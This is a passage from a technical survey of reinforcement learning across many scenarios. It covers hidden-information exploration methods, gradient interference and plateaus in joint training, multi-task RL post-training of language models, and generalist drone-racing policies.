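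*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the epistemic POMDP to learn from recorded data. It distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about one true environment, from tasks that really do vary. More training environments would help only with the first. Enough training zoos would teach the zookeeper to read maps reliably, but extra mazes would not help an agent at an unmarked junction.

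### Policies that find out which scenario they face

A policy with memory can try something, see what happens and adapt. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that memory can in principle handle both hidden states and hidden changes in how the environment responds. It also cites an earlier finding that a well-implemented recurrent policy, whose network carries memory from step to step, can outperform methods specialised for each case.

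*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy across many environments so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. RL², an influential early method from 2016, uses a recurrent policy that keeps its memory over several episodes in the same environment. At test time, the policy adapts by updating this memory while the network's weights stay fixed.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task. After each failure the model writes a reflection, which it reads together with the earlier attempts before trying again. The training return for an action in attempt n also counts later attempts:

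Gₙ = gₙ + 0.6 gₙ₊₁ + 0.36 gₙ₊₂

where gₙ is the return from that action to the end of its own attempt, and gₙ₊₁ and gₙ₊₂ are the full returns of the next two attempts. Suppose the first attempt fails and earns nothing, but reveals enough for the second to succeed and earn 1. Ordinary training gives the first attempt a return of 0 and therefore no reason to explore. LaMer gives it 0.6.

With a four-billion-parameter model, LaMer improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in Webshop, a simulated online shop. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. Identifying hidden scenarios cannot account for all of the gain, because a Sokoban player sees the whole board. Some of it probably comes from correcting earlier mistakes.

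Learning to explore from reward alone takes a lot of practice. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids much of this practice by using an expert that can see the hidden information during training. In the paper's main example, the goal is behind one of three doors and stays there for several episodes. The expert always opens the right door, so a student that copies only the expert's recordings learns to pick a door at random in every episode.

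Their method, ASTEROID, trains the student on its own history of attempts. First the student opens a door, say A, and finds nothing. The program then records which door the expert opens in the same environment and trains the student to predict that choice from its own failed attempt. Across the environments where A fails, the expert opens B half the time and C half the time, so the student learns to try one of those two. The next round uses histories with two attempts, and after failures at A and B the expert always opens C. The trained student needs at most three attempts, while one that guesses at random each time has a 30% chance of failing all three.

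The same training helped a real robot arm pick up a cube with its cameras switched off, by having the arm feel for the cube in one place after another. Over ten trials, its success rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a robot trained only to copy the expert. In simulated manipulation tasks, the method needed about 100 times fewer environment steps than reinforcement learning.

Poddar and colleagues also compared their policy with Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled a simulated arm by writing short programs. The task was to find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it into a hole. Their policy succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%, and they conclude that frontier models still lack this kind of exploration. But with full information, Claude reached about 65% and the expert about 90%, so much of the gap may instead come from Claude's weaker control of the arm.

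A student trained with ASTEROID can gather information only through actions that the expert would take in some version of the environment. It can learn to try a door, but it would not learn to go to the window in the T-maze, because an expert that knows where the goal is has no reason to look. Reinforcement learning could learn to use the window, since looking raises the return, but it might need many more rollouts.

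The result of an action can be informative even without a reward at test time. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) pairs a robot policy with a model that predicts the result of each action. Differences between the predicted and actual results update an internal description of the environment that the policy also uses. This method suits hidden physical properties, such as an object's weight, that change how the environment responds.

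### When learning a shared policy is tractable

Even if an agent can identify the scenario by acting, learning to do so may take many training episodes. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies agents that face one of M environments in each episode without being told which. It proves that the number of training episodes needed can grow exponentially with M. Learning can be efficient if the agent is told after each training episode which environment it was in. A simulator can usually supply this label, even if the finished policy must act without it.

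*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) obtains a similar improvement without labels in a simpler setting, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The result requires that, for any two environments, at least one action's payoffs differ by a known amount γ or more. If episodes are also long enough to identify the environment, the data needed grow polynomially instead of exponentially. The required episode length grows roughly with M²/γ², where M is the number of environments, so doubling M or halving γ makes it about four times as long.

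Handling every scenario with one policy can be exponentially hard even when the agent always knows its state, as in the cases that Malik and colleagues constructed. The difficulty depends on how much the environments differ. If the rewards for any action differ by at most ξ between two environments that otherwise behave identically, the return of any policy differs by at most ξH over H steps. With 100 steps and a difference of 0.001, that is at most 0.1 when the highest possible return is 1, so a policy that does well in one environment will do nearly as well in the others. The exponentially hard cases appear when the differences are about 1/H, or 0.01 in this example.

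Malik and colleagues' polynomial result, for shared policies that are near-optimal from every state, comes from an algorithm that builds the policy one step at a time. It tries each action in a sample of environments, estimates the best return still possible afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. The sample for each step contains

n = (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ)

environments, where |A| is the number of actions, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. For 20 steps, four actions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, n is about 320,000. That is polynomial growth, but it is not cheap.

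The guarantee also weakens quickly if the shared policy is imperfect. If the policy falls short of the best return by up to α from some states, the bound allows an additional loss of 3αH, where H is the number of steps. With α = 0.01 and H = 20, the additional loss could be 0.6 out of 1. Malik and colleagues describe the setting as a toy one, and an engineer can't use their results to determine whether joint training will succeed on ten particular scenarios.

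### Keeping several policies

If no single behaviour works everywhere, the agent can keep several and choose among them. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train a set of different behaviours in a single environment. Their method, SMERL, gives a bonus to behaviours that are easy to tell apart by the states they visit, but only if their return is already close to the best known. In a new environment, the agent tries each behaviour for one episode and keeps the one that scores highest.

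One experiment tested five behaviours of a simulated running robot that had to reach a goal while a force pushed on one of its joints. Returns were negative, and values closer to zero were better. Without the force, behaviour 5 was best, at −72. At a force of 300, behaviour 5 scored −424 and behaviour 1 was best, at −223. At a force of 500, behaviour 3 was best, at −284. Over the six forces tested, the best single behaviour averaged −516, while choosing the best behaviour for each force would average −445.

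Gaining this advantage takes five trial episodes, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be if a failed trial breaks something. The experiment shows only that none of these five behaviours was best everywhere. A policy that sensed the force and adjusted to it might have beaten them all. The behaviours didn't need separate networks either, since SMERL uses one network with an extra input that selects the behaviour.

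*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) also ends up with several policies. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes environments and policies as Python programs, and each new environment targets the weaknesses of the existing policies. COvolve returns a mixture, which is a list of policies with a probability for each, and draws one according to these probabilities at the start of every episode. It chooses the probabilities to maximise the mixture's average success rate in the environment where that rate is lowest.

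The draw doesn't depend on the environment the agent is about to face. Suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time in a maze and 20% in a corridor, and another succeeds 20% of the time in the maze and 100% in the corridor. An even mixture succeeds 60% of the time in both, while a selector that recognised the scenario would reach 100%. The mixture is thus a safeguard for cases in which the agent can't choose well. In the T-maze, mixing "always left" and "always right" evenly gives exactly the coin flip.

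Sygkounas and colleagues compared the mixture with the latest policy alone. In three standard maze tasks that neither had been trained on, both succeeded every time. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1 and the latest policy 0.62, but this difference is weak evidence because the whole procedure was run only twice. Choosing among all the policies with equal probability scored only 0.13, so the mixture's weights matter a lot. The environments produced by the search itself give a stronger reason to keep old policies, because the latest driving policy had become worse at earlier ones.

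### Missing information or insufficient training

The surest evidence that one policy can solve a set of scenarios is a policy that already does, however its developers trained it. The network that learned all 50 Meta-World tasks from recorded experts settled the question for that benchmark. Where no such policy exists, these checks help to separate missing information from insufficient training:

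1. **Compare the inputs.** Record what the policy receives in two conflicting scenarios up to the point where the right actions differ. If the records are identical and no earlier action could have revealed the difference, more training won't help. The agent needs another input, a way to look, or a target that allows for the irreducible regret.
2. **Try to predict the scenario.** Train a separate classifier to name the scenario from the agent's history. If it succeeds on new rollouts, the information is there and the policy isn't using it. If it fails, repeat the test with rollouts that include exploratory actions, because the policy may never have done anything informative.
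3. **Reveal the answer.** Train a version of the policy that receives the scenario's identity as an extra input. If it still fails, missing information cannot be the whole problem. If it succeeds, information may have been missing, but the label may also have reduced interference between scenarios, so this result needs the classifier's support.
4. **Add or remove memory.** If the information appears early and the decision comes later, compare a policy that sees only the current observation with one that remembers the episode.
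5. **Test new scenarios of the same kind.** Good results in training and poor ones on new scenarios point to the zookeeper's problem. More varied training scenarios, or a policy that changes its approach after a failure, will help more than further updates on the old ones.

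## Why joint training stalls

A network can be large enough to represent a good joint policy and still fail to learn it. Training changes the weights in small steps, which can lead them into a region where the average return hardly improves even though some scenarios remain unsolved. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) shows how this happens in a problem small enough to solve exactly.

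### Two scenarios and three weights

The paper's example is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which each rollout is a single action. It has two scenarios and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in scenario 1, action 2 earns 1 in scenario 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The agent sees which scenario it is in, so one policy can succeed every time in both.

The policy has three weights. The weight θ₁ affects only scenario 1, θ₂ affects only scenario 2, and θ₃ is a general preference for action 1 that applies in both. The success rates are

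J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Raising θ₃ helps scenario 1 and hurts scenario 2. The gradients with respect to (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means both scenarios push the weights in the same direction, 0 means the gradients are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and a negative value means they conflict. Here the factors J(1 − J) cancel, so the cosine is −1/2 throughout training.

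Joint training follows the sum of the two gradients. The speed at which J₂ changes is the inner product of ∇J₂ with this sum:

dJ₂/dt = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the rate at which J₂ would improve if the policy trained on scenario 2 alone, and the second is the interference from scenario 1. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time in scenario 1 and 5% of the time in scenario 2. The first term is then 0.0045 and the second 0.0119, so under joint training J₂ falls at a rate of 0.0074, although it would rise if the policy trained on scenario 2 alone. The return in scenario 1 meanwhile rises at a rate of 0.113, so the average return also rises, which masks the decline in scenario 2.

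Schaul and colleagues call this *winner-take-all* learning. When J₁ is 50%, it happens whenever J₂ is below about 15%. If both success rates start near zero and neither scenario is favoured in advance, more than half of the possible starting points lie in a winner-take-all region.

### Where the plateau comes from

The interference fades once the policy has mastered scenario 1, because J₁(1 − J₁) approaches zero as J₁ approaches 1. But by then the success rate in scenario 2 has fallen, which slows learning there because the learning speed is roughly proportional to J₂². The policy rarely tries the right action in scenario 2, so it rarely receives the reward that would make that action more likely. The learning curve goes flat until the success rate in scenario 2 slowly recovers.

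Supervised learning doesn't have this problem in the same network, because it shows the policy the correct action instead of waiting for the policy to try it. Its gradient for scenario 2 is (1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1), without the factor J₂. The table gives the time scenario 2 takes to reach a 50% success rate when the policy trains on it alone, in the time units of the equation above.

| Starting success rate | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
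|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |

Starting from a success rate 50 times lower makes reinforcement learning about 40 times slower, but only doubles the time supervised learning takes. The cosine between the supervised gradients is still −1/2. With success rates of 50% and 5%, scenario 2 improves at a rate of 0.067 under joint supervised training, compared with 0.090 when trained alone, so interference slows learning by about a quarter but doesn't reverse it.

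The long plateaus occur only when gradients conflict and the training data depend on the policy's current success. In simulations that started from an average success rate of 10%, a fifth of the on-policy runs passed through a plateau where the total success rate rose by 0.00001 or less per unit of time. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained a separate network for each scenario, and also when they kept the shared network but collected data with random actions.

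GRPO, a group-relative method commonly used for language models, weakens the effect but does not remove it. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces the factor J(1 − J) in each gradient with its square root. If scenario 1 has a 50% success rate, scenario 2 then gets worse only when its own success rate is below 6.7%, rather than 15%.

More scenarios produce more plateaus. When Schaul and colleagues ran the bandit with eight contexts and eight actions, the policy typically learned about three contexts together, hit a plateau, and then learned the others one at a time. Each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before. The researchers suggest two reasons. The last contexts have been subject to interference the longest, so they start from very low success rates. Also, any step that helps a late context may damage contexts the policy has already learned,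 and the next step repairs that damage, so only changes that don't affect the earlier contexts last.

The bandit is designed so that every pair of contexts conflicts, but training on one real scenario can also improve performance on another. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that some multi-task training shows no visible plateaus. They also warn that averaging the learning curves of many runs hides plateaus, because each run flattens at a different time.

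### Evidence from language models

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found signs of winner-take-all learning in mathematics. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's and kept falling. The trained model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it stopped solving some that it used to solve occasionally.

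To look for interference, they took correct solutions written by the original model and measured how each update changed their probability. For a small learning rate η, an update on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by about

η · A(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

where A is the advantage. A correct answer to one problem has a positive advantage, so reinforcing it makes another problem's correct answer less likely if the two gradients conflict. The probability of the original correct solutions fell as training went on, and larger falls went with larger losses in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

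A model may assign a lower probability to an old solution because it has switched to a different correct one, so the lower probability alone doesn't show that the model has become worse at the problem. The fall in success over 256 attempts is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that conflict between problems is the cause, since a model that varies its answers less also gains less from extra attempts.

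Interference can also hurt the scenarios that the policy already handles well. In *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the training objective is pass@k, or success within k attempts. The gradient for a prompt with success rate p is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

w = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

In training on pass@10, a prompt solved 10% of the time has a weight of 3.9 and one solved 86% of the time has a weight of about 0.0000002, so the easier prompt has almost no effect.

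Barakat and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two prompts that look almost the same to the policy but need different answers, so their gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.98. One large update on pass@10 raised average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Their formulas imply that the hard prompt's success rate rose from 10% to about 21%, while the easy prompt's fell from 86% to about 72%. Here the scenario with the higher success rate suffers, whereas in Schaul and colleagues' example it is the one with the lower rate. The gradients conflict in both cases, and the weights in the objective determine which scenario suffers.

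Gradients from different tasks can also differ greatly in size. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. In a mixture of coding, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, the squared length of the simple arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, or about 5.7 times their length.

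Tasks with longer gradients have more influence on joint training, but the model does not necessarily have more to learn from them. Coding had one of the lowest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, the average test score fell in five of six comparisons. They found no explanation for the differences in gradient length in the rewards, the advantages or the length of the answers.

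Imbalance can slow a task even if no gradients conflict. Suppose two orthogonal gradients have lengths 5.7 and 1, and the training program shortens their sum to length 1, a common safeguard against unstable steps. Progress on the task with the smaller gradient is then only 17% of what it would be if that task were trained alone. Wu and colleagues did not test a correction, so their results show that the imbalance exists but not how much it reduces performance.

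### Evidence that tasks can coexist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (August 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding, either with all the data mixed or one domain after another. They also compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates written solutions.

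Compared with the original model, supervised training in stages lowered scores by 23.1% on average, while reinforcement learning raised them by 24.9% when done in stages and by 12.6% when done on mixed data. These gains are relative and averaged over the four domains. In percentage points they are about 8 and 4, and science and logic account for most of the difference between them.

The gap between staged and mixed training was smaller when Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. Over six benchmarks, staged training gained 10.2 points and mixed training 8.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.5 and 5.6. Specialists, each trained on one domain, gained 9.3 and 6.5 points in their own domains at the two model sizes, so mixed training came within a point of them. This is good evidence that joint training does not always stall badly, although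 it covers only four domains and small models.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the *updates*, or total weight changes, of specialists trained on different domains. The cosines between reinforcement-learning updates were around 0.00001, while those between supervised updates were around 0.1 or more. The reinforcement-learning updates were also over a hundred times smaller.

Part of the explanation is that the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Any push on the weights that all the answers to a prompt share therefore cancels, and only the differences between the answers remain. Zhu and colleagues prove that these differences limit how large the inner product of two tasks' gradients can be. In supervised learning, the limit depends on the whole gradient, which is much larger in their measurements.

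If the updates really are independent, it should be possible to train the specialists separately and add their updates together. Zhu and colleagues call this Parallel-RL. In its simplest version:

1. Start a separate run for each domain from the same original model.
2. Subtract the original weights from each finished model to get its update.
3. Add all the updates to the original weights.

They report that the sum kept about 95% of the specialists' performance, but the original model already had much of that performance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the specialists improved on the original by 6.5 points and the sum by 3.3, so adding the updates lost about half of the gain from training. For the smaller model, it lost about 30%.

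A short extra round of training, with 5% as many examples as the original training set, more than recovered the loss and brought the gains to 10.7 and 8.0 points. These gains exceed the specialists', but the specialists did not get the extra round.

### Damage from updates that don't seem to conflict

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found substantial interference in a similar experiment. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in stages on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. The model scored 66.5 on mathematics after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 at the end. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, mixed training did better than training in stages, averaging 65.6 against 64.3.

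Yet in the mixed run, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. The explanation Ding and colleagues offer starts from what a later change of weights δ does to the mathematics loss:

change in loss = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the end of the mathematics stage, and H is its curvature, averaged along the path of the change. A cosine between gradients reflects only the first term. Once training on mathematics converges, g is small, so most of the damage can come from the second term.

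For example, the loss 50x² + ½y² is lowest when x and y are both zero. The gradient there is zero, so no direction conflicts with it. But moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving y by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. A small update for a later task can therefore greatly increase the earlier task's loss if it moves a sensitive weight.

Several measurements fit this account. The neurons that changed most overlapped little between domains, but those most active during mathematics and question answering overlapped much more, so a change made for one domain could still affect the other. Ding and colleagues then undid the question-answering update on the weights of neurons that were active in both domains and that training on the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Undoing 9.8% of the update recovered 57% of the lost mathematics score and lowered the question-answering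 score by only 0.13 points. Undoing 1.3% recovered 20% of the lost mathematics score, while undoing a random 1.3% recovered none.

The curvature measurements are less consistent. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss was at least four times as curved in the selected direction as in random ones, but at two later checkpoints the curvature in that direction was negative. The main results also come from single training runs.

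Briefly training on mathematics again worked better than reverting weights. It raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to the specialist's 66.8, with little change in the other domains. A policy may therefore recover a lost skill quickly, which would be unlikely if later training had erased it.

### Reconciling the results

The near-zero cosines that Zhu and colleagues measured don't rule out interference. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.00003, so a value near 0.00001 shows only that the updates share no overall direction. They could still overlap harmfully in a few sensitive weights. Cosines of +0.5 and −0.5 in two equally weighted parts of a network would also average to zero. Ding and colleagues found conflicts within individual layers that cancelled out in the whole model.

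The Parallel-RL results suggest the same, because adding nearly orthogonal updates still lost 30% to 50% of the gains. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning causes less interference between tasks than supervised fine-tuning, as Zhu and colleagues found, but that a near-zero cosine between updates does not prove that the tasks are independent.

The timing of the measurements may matter too. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares consecutive updates instead of two gradients at the same point. It records how one update changes each token's log-probability and checks whether the next update reverses the change. This *backtracking* correlated with later damage to a task at 0.40, while cosines between gradients at a single point correlated with it at about −0.2. The evidence is modest, since the 95% interval for the backtracking correlation runs from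 0.05 to 0.69.

None of this explains why training in stages beat mixed training in one study and lost in the other. Question answering caused three-quarters of the fall in mathematics, so creative writing, which has no checkable answers, doesn't account for most of it. The order of the stages may partly explain the different results. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and general chat in both orders. The model ended 9.6 points below a chat specialist in chat when chat came second, but only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist in mathematics when mathematics came second. They attribute the difference to mathematics training making the model's answers less varied, which leaves it less to explore in the next stage.

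A direct test would compare training the same model on the same domains in stages and mixed together, with several stage orders, several random seeds and the same number of rollouts per domain. The success rate in every domain after each stage would show where the damage occurs, and the cosines within each layer could then be checked against the damage to see whether they could have predicted it.

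### Changing the update

If gradients conflict, the training program can alter them before it changes the weights. The best-known method is PCGrad, or *gradient surgery*, from 2020. When the inner product of two gradients g₁ and g₂ is negative, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. This removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. The update is the sum of the two new gradients.

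An alternative is to rescale the gradients so that every scenario has the same influence. The table shows both methods on the two-scenario bandit, with success rates of 50% and 5%. The rescaled update has the same total length as the plain sum.

| Method | Change in scenario 1 | Change in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each scenario trained alone | +0.125 | +0.0045 |
| Plain sum | +0.113 | −0.0074 |
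| PCGrad | +0.094 | +0.0034 |
| Gradients rescaled to equal length | +0.057 | +0.011 |

PCGrad stops the decline in scenario 2, but progress there remains slow because the policy still rarely earns a reward. Rescaling makes progress in scenario 2 more than twice as fast as training alone, but slows progress in scenario 1. The gradient of a rarely solved scenario comes from a few lucky rollouts, so rescaling also amplifies their noise. Neither method helps if every rollout fails, because there is then no gradient to project or rescale.

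Projection has little effect when the cosine is close to zero. At a cosine of −0.01, it removes a component only 1% as long as the gradient. Cai and colleagues therefore apply PCGrad separately to each *module* of a language model, such as the attention block of one layer, where conflicts may be stronger than in the whole model.

A Llama and a Qwen model were trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat. The table gives average scores over benchmarks for mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

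| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| PCGrad on the whole model | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| PCGrad on each module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

Most of the gain came from the ordinary method, and the modular version added less than a point. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following to the Llama model's training, the modular version's advantage grew to 2.3 points (32.6 versus 30.3).

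The gains are also uneven. On Qwen, whole-model PCGrad raised the chat average from 38.0 to 49.4, but the entire gain came from one of three chat benchmarks, which rose from 26.2 to 62.5. The mathematics average hardly changed. Changing the proportions of the data did not remove the interference either. A Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

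*One Step, One Lead* introduces a method that gives one domain a larger weight at each training step. Within that domain, the method discourages the update from raising the probability of tokens that the previous update made less likely. On a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score was 5.7% higher than that of modular PCGrad. But replacing its token weights with random ones cut the score by half, which suggests that some of these runs became unstable. The comparison may therefore reflect differences in stability more than ordinary interference.

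In robotics and games, some of the imbalance comes from the *critic*, the second network that learns to predict returns. If the critic trains on squared errors, a task with rewards ten times larger can produce gradients many times larger. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) instead trains the critic as a classifier that assigns a probability to each of many ranges of return, using a cross-entropy loss. This balanced the gradients across tasks better than rescaling the rewards, which only partly solved the problem.

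### Larger and modular networks

Letting scenarios share fewer weights also reduces interference. In the bandit, removing the shared preference θ₃ would eliminate the interference. Modular networks remove some of the sharing, for example by giving each task its own output layer or its own way of combining a set of subnetworks, but skills transfer less easily between tasks that share less. Many of these designs also work only when the agent's current task is known.

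A larger plain network may work as well as a specialised design. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared plain networks with three specialised designs on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, using ten random seeds. When the plain network's layers were widened to give it about as many parameters as each specialised design, it matched or beat those designs on both the ten-task and the 50-task set. Much of the specialised designs' reported advantage may therefore come from their size. Widening the plain network further gave smaller and smaller gains.

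The critic benefited most from the extra size. On the ten tasks, McLean and colleagues could shrink the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 400 or 200 with little effect on performance, but shrinking the critic by the same amount made performance much worse. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to predict returns for every task. Since the agent uses the critic only during training, the finished policy can stay small. This result doesn't apply directly to language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic.

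Large networks trained on few tasks also lost some of their ability to learn new things, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Networks of similar size trained on more tasks kept more of that ability. Adding tasks can therefore help a large network, even though it creates more opportunities for conflict.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) reports a similar benefit for simulated humanoid robots. Its method learns a shared model of how the robot moves and uses it to train the policy. Average performance on the same eight tasks rose as the number of tasks trained together went from one to four to nine, with the total number of environment steps held constant. The gradients for walking and running were also more similar than in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, which has no such model. The tasks share a body and its physics, so much of what the network learns for one is useful for the others.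 The benefit will probably be smaller for scenarios that are less closely related.

Given these results, it is sensible to try a larger critic or a wider network before a specialised design. McLean and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that projection methods do not clearly outperform ordinary training with good regularisation (standard measures against overfitting). Cai and colleagues report more recent gains from projection in language models, so it may be more useful there.

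### What to log

The most important thing to record is each scenario's success rate over time, measured on fresh rollouts and kept separately for each run. In winner-take-all learning, one scenario's success rate stalls or falls while others improve, then recovers once they level off. Low success rates take many rollouts to measure. With 200 rollouts, a success rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 4% could not be distinguished from noise.

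The length of each scenario's gradient shows whether a few scenarios dominate the update. Engineers should measure it before clipping or rescaling the gradient. They should also compare it with the scenario's change in success rate, because a long gradient does not imply fast learning. With hundreds of scenarios, it is more practical to group similar ones and record one gradient per group.

Gradient cosines between scenarios should cover individual layers or modules as well as the whole network, and they need a correction for noise. If random variation between rollouts contributes ten times as much to a gradient's squared length as the true signal does, two scenarios with a true cosine of −0.5 will have a measured cosine of about −0.045, which makes the conflict look harmless. The noise can be measured by splitting each scenario's rollouts into two halves and computing the cosine between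 the halves' gradients. In this example it would be about 0.09, whereas without noise it would be 1. Dividing −0.045 by 0.09 recovers the true value of −0.5, provided that both scenarios are equally noisy and each half is as large as the batches used for the first measurement.

These records can't show how well the policy would have learned a scenario without training on the others. That requires a control run, which starts from a copy of the joint policy at the point where it stalled and trains on the stalled scenario alone, with the same learning rate and as many rollouts of that scenario as in the joint run. If the success rate rises, the other scenarios were holding it back, and changing the update or the network may help. If it stays flat, the policy may never be earning a reward, may lack information it needs, or may have lost plasticity, the ability to learn. A second control run from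 the original weights can test for lost plasticity. If the success rate rises in this run but not in the first, the earlier joint training has made the scenario harder to learn.

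## Building skills that carry over between scenarios

Scenarios compete less for a network's weights if one behaviour solves several of them. A *general skill* is behaviour that a policy learns in some scenarios and that raises its success, or speeds up its learning, in others. A memorised solution works only in the scenario where the policy learned it. The two can look identical during training, so engineers have to measure the difference in scenarios the policy has not trained on:

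gain without further training = success rate in new scenarios after training − success rate there before

speed-up = training needed from scratch / training needed when starting from the trained policy

If training raises success from 30% to 70% in the training scenarios and from 30% to 50% in new ones, half of the improvement carried over. If success in the new ones stays at 30%, the policy may have memorised its solutions. It may also have learned something that helps only after further training, so any speed-up in that training has to be measured separately.

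A new scenario may move the objects or require known skills in a new order. *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems, for a robot that learned from demonstrations rather than from reward. A language model proposed what each skill should depend on, for example that a grasp should depend only on the gripper's position relative to the object. With two demonstrations per task, the resulting policies succeeded 89.6% of the time outside the demonstrated conditions, compared with 37.9% for a method that made the same assumption for every skill. On a different set of longer tasks, the system solved 8 of 16 combinations of skills that no demonstration had contained. A robot that performs well when objects move may therefore still be unable to combine its skills freely.

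### Memorising a track or learning to fly

Drone racing shows the difference between memorising a solution and learning a general skill. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, each scenario is a racetrack, defined by the positions and angles of its gates. The policy receives the drone's orientation and velocity, its own last action, and the relative positions of the next two gates, then sets the drone's thrust and rotation speed. The policy isn't told which track it is on, so if it learned to fly from one gate to the next, it could use that skill on any track.

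Policies trained on a single track did not learn this. One of them crashed on an unfamiliar track because it turned right at the first gate, as its training track had required, instead of left. In another test, the researchers added a gate to a specialist's own track, on the path it already flew, so it did not need to change course. It still lost control after passing the new gate and crashed.

The generalist trained on many tracks in parallel. The program made each track by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points and placing gates along it. When the policy's return on a track stopped changing, the program usually replaced that track with a new one. It made about 3,000 such replacements during training. On tracks it had not trained on, the generalist succeeded in 69.8% of attempts, and a version that saw the gates only through a camera succeeded in 60.8%. An earlier method for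 training generalists succeeded in 2.4%, and the single-track specialists succeeded in 0.0%.

The table gives simulated lap times in seconds on four tracks designed by people. Each specialist trained on the track in its row, and the generalist trained on none of them.

| Track | Specialist | Generalist | Earlier generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 7.51 |
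| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 4.94 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | crashed |

The generalist's laps took between 9% and 37% longer than the specialists', and about 18% longer on average. The 14.52% average given earlier is lower because it is a share of the generalist's longer lap time. On a real drone, the generalist completed all four tracks every time, and its laps took 6.6% longer on average than in simulation.

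Fine-tuning the generalist on a single track also took 23% as many training iterations as training a specialist from scratch, and it produced faster laps. That figure leaves out the generalist's own training, so this approach reduces total training only when someone needs policies for several tracks.

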